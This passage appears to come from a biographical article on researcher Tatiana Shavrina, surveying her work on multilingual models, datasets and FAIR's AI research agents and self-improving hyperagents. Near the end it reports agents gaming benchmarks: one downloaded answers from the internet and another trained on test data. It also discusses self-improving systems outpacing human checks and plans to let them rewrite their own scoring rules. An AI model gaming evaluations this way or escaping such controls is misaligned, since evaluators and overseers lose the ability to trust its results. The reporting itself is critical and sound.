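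mGPT did much worse at labelling the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Given four examples, the smaller model was right 24 per cent of the time and the larger one, ten times its size, 21 per cent, while older models fully trained on the task reached 75 to 80 per cent. On a test of factual knowledge with three possible answers, mGPT scored at least 60 per cent in the Germanic and Romance languages but less than 50 per cent in the Slavic ones.

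Another group adapted the smaller mGPT model and won one part of a 2022 shared task on grammar in several languages. Shavrina's team trained the same model further on one language at a time, using texts that other researchers helped to collect, and released 23 single-language versions. One is for Mari, a language of the Volga region that was not among the model's original 61 languages.

### BLOOM and WikiOmnia

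Shavrina had a much smaller part in BLOOM, a freely available model with 176 billion parameters, trained on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, an international collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants, built the model using a French public supercomputer. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) list her among some 70 people under "Evaluation and Interpretability", along with Mikhailov, Taktasheva and several colleagues from AIRI. She is not one of the paper's "major contributors", and she claims no leading role on her own page.

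In *WikiOmnia*, Pisarevskaya and Shavrina (2022) wanted to create more material for training programs to answer questions about a text. Shavrina's share of the work was probably large, since the paper has only two authors. The main Russian collection, SberQuAD, had about 50,000 questions written by people. The two researchers trained Sber's models ruGPT-3 XL and ruT5 on it, then used each to generate three questions with answers for the opening summary of every article in the Russian Wikipedia. From a summary about the Japanese director Kōichi Mashimo, for example, ruT5 generated a question about who founded the animation studio Bee Train.

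The models also produced a lot of nonsense. When one summary described a mushroom's edibility, ruT5 generated a question about its ability to change colour. To catch such cases, a third model answered each question from the summary, and the pair was kept only if the new answer was the same as the original or nearly the same. Other filters removed pairs with names that did not occur in the summary, questions with more than one question word, and near-duplicates.

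| Model | Pairs generated | Pairs left after filtering | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ruGPT-3 XL | 7,930,873 | about 164,000 | 2% |
| ruT5 | 7,991,040 | over 3,400,000 | 43% |

In total, about 3.5 million of 15.9 million pairs survived, though these could still contain wrong numbers. A model trained on 300,000 of the surviving ruT5 pairs gave exactly the right answer to 58.4 per cent of SberQuAD's test questions, against 66.5 per cent for one trained on the human questions. Training on 100,000 generated pairs first and the human questions afterwards gave 67.0 per cent, but that half-point gain disappeared when training on the human questions went on for longer. WikiOmnia was very large for a Russian dataset, but for this task it added little to the 50,000 human questions.

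### Many languages at AIRI

From 2021 Shavrina was also research project director for language and multimodality at AIRI. Several of her papers from this period name both AIRI and a Sber company, so the two jobs are hard to separate. But she and her AIRI colleagues returned to the linguistic question of how much grammar a model learns, and from which languages.

*Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov and colleagues, 2022), which lists Shavrina last of five authors, used probing to test whether grammatical properties can be read off a model's internal states. The team ran sentences from Universal Dependencies through a model and recorded the numbers it produced at each layer. They then used a simple classifier to predict a property from those numbers, such as whether a sentence's main verb was in the past tense. If the classifier succeeds, the model has stored that information in some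 form. The team built 1,927 such tests, for 80 grammatical features in 104 languages, and ran them on mBERT (the multilingual version of BERT) and a similar model, XLM-R.

Results varied with language family but were not significantly linked to script. The team concluded that mBERT handles features typical of western European languages better than features specific to other languages, such as Wolof's noun classes or Hebrew's verb patterns.

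The evidence for this is mixed. Hungarian, Chinese and Urdu were among mBERT's best languages. The worst were Akuntsu and Tupinambá, two languages of Brazil for which the team had only 79 and 593 examples, so the classifier may have had too little to learn from. The paper also contradicts itself by listing Welsh consonant mutation and a feature of Polish participles among the ten best-recognised categories, then describing both as poorly solved in its limitations section.

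The next study, *Super donors and super recipients* (Protasov, Stakovskii and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training a model on one language can help it with another. Protasov, again a co-author, was listed first of five and Shavrina fourth, with a note that she did the work while at AIRI. The team took mT5, a multilingual model from Google, and trained it further on one of 158 "donor" languages with plenty of text. They then measured its perplexity on 31 "recipient" languages with very little text, which they used only for testing. Doing this for every donor gave 4,898 language pairs.

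Perplexity fell for only 16 of the 31 recipient languages, even with the best donor for each. Slovene and Afrikaans each helped 14 recipients, more than any other donor, and English was not among the top donors. Training on Slovene cut the perplexity for Nanai, an unrelated language of the Russian Far East, from 73 to 38.

To explain this, the team measured what share of a recipient's distinct tokens also occurred in the donor. Perplexity tended to fall more when the overlap was greater, but the relationship was modest, with a correlation of −0.33 that accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation. Pairs from the same family tended to do slightly worse. This finding is tentative, because the analysis used only 21 of 194 recorded language features and there were exceptions, such as Komi-Zyrian, whose best donor was its close relative Komi-Yazva.

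One of the paper's headline findings, that Guaraní and Coptic benefit from almost any donor language, looks wrong. In the paper's own results, Coptic's perplexity more than doubled with its best donor, from 4.7 to 10.2. AIRI repeated the finding in its summary.

Later studies found that a language can be a better donor than recipient, or the reverse, but they differ on the pattern. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found that English, French, German and several other well-resourced languages were strong in both roles. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), where the models learned from examples in the prompt, good donors were nearly always poor recipients, with a correlation of −0.93.

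Some of the text for the transfer study came from archives of endangered languages, which field linguists built by recording speakers and writing down what they said. Since 2022 Shavrina has helped to organise the yearly Workshop on NLP Applications to Field Linguistics, which covers language technology for such work. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in computational linguistics, lists the proceedings on its page *Tatiana Shavrina*. The fifth edition took place in 2026. She is one of six people who have edited all five volumes, along with Serikov and Ekaterina Voloshina, her co-authors on the AIRI studies.

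## What has she worked on since leaving Sber and AIRI?

Shavrina joined Snap in 2023. According to The Org, she was a principal machine-learning engineer and led the development of language models for My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Her profile there gives two dates, July and November 2023, without making clear which is her start date, and still lists the job as current. She had moved to Meta by February 2026, when a paper listed her at FAIR. She probably moved about a year earlier, because her Hugging Face profile includes a February 2025 paper on AI research agents, the subject she now works on.

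In UCL ELLIS's *Advancing Scientific Research with AI Research Agents* (2026), the announcement of a March talk at University College London, she writes that "my team and me at FAIR" work on agents that speed up AI research. Her examples are ablations (removing one part of a system to see what it contributed), the search for better neural network designs, and long series of experiments. It is unclear how much of FAIR's work on agents she directs. On a blog, Shagun, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, reports having led FAIR's AI Research Agents initiative.

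### Emotions in games and ethical dilemmas

Shavrina was also the thirteenth of 15 authors on *EAI* (Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, 2024), a study of how emotions in a prompt affect a language model's decisions. The paper lists her at the Institute of Linguistics of the Russian Academy of Sciences and doesn't mention Snap. The researchers told models that they were angry, sad, happy, disgusted or afraid, then had them judge moral scenarios or play games from experimental economics. Some prompts also gave a cause for the emotion, either the other player or an outside event.

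When prompted with negative emotions, Meta's LLaMA 2 models tended to call everything wrong. This made them much better at recognising wrong behaviour but worse at recognising acceptable behaviour, so they were no better overall at telling the two apart. As with TAPE's ethics tasks, overall accuracy can hide a bias towards one answer.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People offer 41 per cent on average. When the game was in Russian, Sber's GigaChat offered 40 per cent and GPT-4 offered 50. In the Dictator Game, where the recipient has no say, people give 28 per cent, while GigaChat gave 36 and GPT-4 again gave 50. Mozikov and colleagues concluded that a model behaves more like people in the main language it was trained in. But they used the same human figures for both languages, so their results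 don't show whether GigaChat resembles Russian speakers in particular.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, anger and fear led to more betrayal and happiness led to more cooperation, as in experiments with people. The 15 authors judged that current models were "not yet ready for direct decision-making". Their experiments support the narrower concern that a few words about mood can change a model's decisions. They didn't test whether anything like a mood arises when the prompt doesn't mention one.

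### How a research agent works

*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes tasks in which an AI research agent starts with a problem, a dataset and a rule for scoring the result. The agent must write code that trains a model and saves that model's predictions for a set of test inputs.

The agent's language model proposes an approach and writes a program. The agent runs the program, reads the output, including any error messages, then fixes mistakes and tries again. When the program works, the agent submits it for scoring, and the system stores the code with its score. The next attempt modifies a stored program or combines two. When time runs out, the system picks one program as its final entry.

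*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run, on predicting magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. The agent gave its model a second quantity to predict during training, and the score fell. But the log showed that training had taken only 15 minutes of a possible nine hours and that the error was still falling when it stopped. The agent therefore kept the idea and trained a larger model for longer. The result would have earned a bronze medal in the original competition, and later changes raised it to gold.

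### Benchmarks for research agents

MLGym, the subject of the February 2025 paper, has 13 tasks from several areas of AI. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), it measures how much agents improve on a working solution they are given. A second benchmark followed in June 2025, with Bingchen Zhao as first author and Shavrina as sixth. In it, agents try to reproduce improvements that people had already made to NanoGPT, a small program for training language models.

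*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving agents no starting code. Shavrina is the 35th of its 37 authors. The benchmark's 20 tasks come from recent research papers in fields including language modelling, mathematics, bioinformatics and forecasting. On each task, the best published result counts as a score of 1, while a minimal baseline or a failed submission scores 0.

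The overall score is the arithmetic mean, which Shavrina and Malykh had argued against in 2021. With the geometric mean they favored, though, a single failed submission would reduce the overall score to zero.

In her London talk, Shavrina reported that agents beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16. Even on those four, the agents did not reach the theoretical maximum score, so the benchmark could still measure further progress.

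### AIRA2 and the problem of noisy scores

AIRA2, a research agent from FAIR, did better on both AIRS-Bench and MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. Shavrina is the 16th of its 25 authors. An earlier agent for MLE-bench, presented by Edan Toledo and colleagues in 2025, had got worse when it ran for longer. Choosing each run's final program by its true test score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The usual explanation was overfitting, in which a program fits the data used to choose it so closely that it does worse on new data.

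Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the scores were unreliable. Earlier agents had divided the data anew for each attempt and reported their own results, so a lucky division or a bug in the scoring code could make a poor program look excellent, and later attempts would build on it. For AIRA2, they divided the labelled data once, with 80 per cent for training models, 10 per cent for guiding the search and 10 per cent for choosing which program to enter. A separate program does all the scoring and gives the agent only its score on the search portion, not the correct answers.

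They measured performance by percentile rank, the share of other entrants the agent would have beaten in a competition. With hidden evaluation, AIRA2 averaged 71.8 after one day and 76.0 after three days. Without it, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3.

Test results kept improving when the final program was chosen by its search score, and using the unseen portion to choose made little difference. If the agent had been overfitting to the search portion, choosing by search score should have given worse and worse test results. This is good evidence against overfitting in runs of up to three days, though the team expects it may appear with more computing power. The experiment doesn't show how much of the earlier decline came from lucky divisions and how much from faulty scoring code, because the new procedure removed both at once.

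AIRA2 also runs eight attempts at a time, each on its own graphics card, and all eight draw on the same store of programs. Without this sharing, eight cards scored little better than one after three days, at 65.2 against 63.5.

With a newer language model, Gemini 3.1, AIRA2 scored 81.5 after a day on 30 MLE-bench competitions. Its best rival, CobraAgent, scored 72.7 with one card. After three hours, when AIRA2's eight cards had used as much computing time as CobraAgent's one card uses in a day, AIRA2 scored 71.7, slightly behind. Its lead at 24 hours therefore depends heavily on extra hardware, though its agent had to train on only 80 per cent of the data. CobraAgent won a medal in more of its runs, 79 per cent to 72, but AIRA2 won gold far more often, 41 per cent to 17.

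On AIRS-Bench, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 tasks. The team then read the code and accepted only six of these results. In one of the other five, on financial questions, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the answers from the internet and looking them up in a table it had built. In another, the English counterpart of the trophy-and-suitcase task in Russian SuperGLUE, it had trained on AIRS-Bench's test data.

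Four of the six accepted results predicted molecular properties, with improvements of 8 to 29 per cent. The fifth forecast demand for rides, and the sixth was a pronoun task. The paper describes all six models as trained from scratch, but the pronoun solution used DeBERTa, an existing language model. The team says that the gains came from combining known techniques, as Kaggle competitors do, and that none was a fundamental advance.

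These tasks all come with a dataset and a score to improve. Research questions often have neither, and the agents do much worse without them. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that agents had done all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is about self-improving agents, which rewrite their own code and build on the versions that perform better. Shavrina is the last of its eight authors and one of two corresponding authors. According to the paper's note on contributions, Jenny Zhang, who was an intern at Meta, led the study, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Shavrina and four others gave feedback on the method and the manuscript.

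The study builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and other colleagues presented in 2025. In that system, a coding agent edits its own code, takes a programming test and goes into an archive from which later versions start. An agent that programs better is also better at rewriting itself, so one gain leads to another. This doesn't hold in other fields, since an agent that learns to write better poems doesn't become better at editing code. The agent also can't change one step, a prompt written by people for working out what to improve next.

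A hyperagent removes this restriction by combining two parts in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program, it can also rewrite its own procedure for making improvements.

Each run begins with one simple hyperagent. Its language model never changes, and its meta agent has a command line, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads the results so far and produces an edited copy of the program. The system tests the copy on a few tasks, then on the rest if it does well enough, and adds it to the archive as long as it runs. It keeps even copies that score worse than their parents, because later edits may turn them into good ones.

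The chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(*a* − *m*))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the version's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores, and *n* is the number of working copies it has already produced. Suppose *m* is 0.6. A version that scores 0.6 and has produced four copies gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.4 and has produced none gets 0.12. The weaker version is slightly more likely to be picked, which stops the search from getting stuck on an early success.

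Zhang and colleagues tested this on two tasks at once. In the first, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the second, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible.

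The team compared hyperagents with four controls. One kept the meta agent unchanged. Another had no archive, so each version replaced the last. The third was the original Darwin Gödel Machine, and the fourth was the same system with its fixed prompt rewritten by hand for the two jobs. The table gives the median test score over five runs, along with scores for existing human-written solutions.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
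|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The paper review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but the real gain in predicting decisions is closer to 20 points than 70. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. One later version accepted 99 per cent of papers and was right 49 per cent of the time, so an agent that answers in the right format can score about half without any judgment. The zeros for three of the controls probably also mean that most of their runs never solved the formatting problem.

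The robot results are easier to interpret. The existing solution rewards height, so the robot stands as tall as it can and stays there. Hyperagents nearly always found reward functions that made it jump, which requires crouching first. The hand-customised system often got stuck on reward functions that made it stand.

Hyperagents had the higher median on both jobs, but their lead over the hand-customised system was not statistically significant. With only five runs each, a modest difference could easily go undetected. The results do show that hyperagents can do about as well as the older system without anyone rewriting a prompt for each new job. In programming, where the older system needs no rewriting, it scored slightly higher, at 0.307 to the hyperagents' 0.267.

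The meta agents also built tools that nobody had asked for, including a record of past scores and a file of notes. According to one note, the latest version was accepting 94 per cent of papers and judging only 52 per cent correctly because the previous edit had overcorrected. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejecting a paper.

To test whether such habits help with a new job, the team gave hyperagents from the first two jobs 50 rounds to learn to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agents could no longer rewrite themselves, so any progress had to come from what they had already learned. They produced graders that matched the experts' marks 63 per cent of the time, while the original meta agent and those from the hand-customised system had a median of zero. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the task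 agent, so the useful part was the improvement procedure. But here too the starting agents scored zero because of formatting, and some of the gain came from fixing that.

This head start mattered less in longer runs. When the meta agents could rewrite themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown unlimited or accelerating self-improvement.

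### Safety, and what Shavrina says herself

The safety discussion in *Hyperagents* is the joint view of its eight authors. They ran all agent-written code in isolated containers with limited time, memory and computing power and no general internet access. People supervised the experiments, and the team published the logs of every prompt, code change and result. The agents could not edit the scoring program or the task data, and never saw the final test tasks. *Hyperagents* says these restrictions keep the test answers from leaking but don't stop an agent from gaming its training scores.

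Such gaming is one of three risks they discuss, and AIRA2's table of downloaded answers shows that this already happens. The second is that an agent trained on human decisions will reproduce and may amplify their biases, as a paper reviewer trained on past acceptances would. The third is that self-improving systems may change faster than people can check them. For the first two risks, the authors recommend varied tests that people renew regularly, careful choice of data, and human oversight. They offer less on the third, and write that safeguards like theirs may become strained or unworkable as the systems grow more capable.

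Their plans for future work add to this worry. They kept the scoring and the choice of parents fixed partly for safety, yet they propose letting later systems change both, and eventually the environment they run in and their hardware. In a first trial, hyperagents that could rewrite the rule for choosing parents averaged 0.491 over the two jobs, against 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was significant, so giving up that control has brought no measurable benefit so far. The researchers make further progress conditional on "sufficient safety considerations", but they don't say what would count as sufficient.

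Shavrina's statements under her own name are more optimistic. The abstract of her London talk describes agents as "poised to transform the landscape of scientific research" and doesn't discuss risks, though it reports 16 tasks on which they fell short. Her biography on Underline calls her "passionate about NLP, AGI and open-source". Her interest in open source goes back to Taiga and continues with *Hyperagents*, which published its code and logs. Outsiders can use these to check the experiments, but anyone can also run the system without the precautions its authors took.
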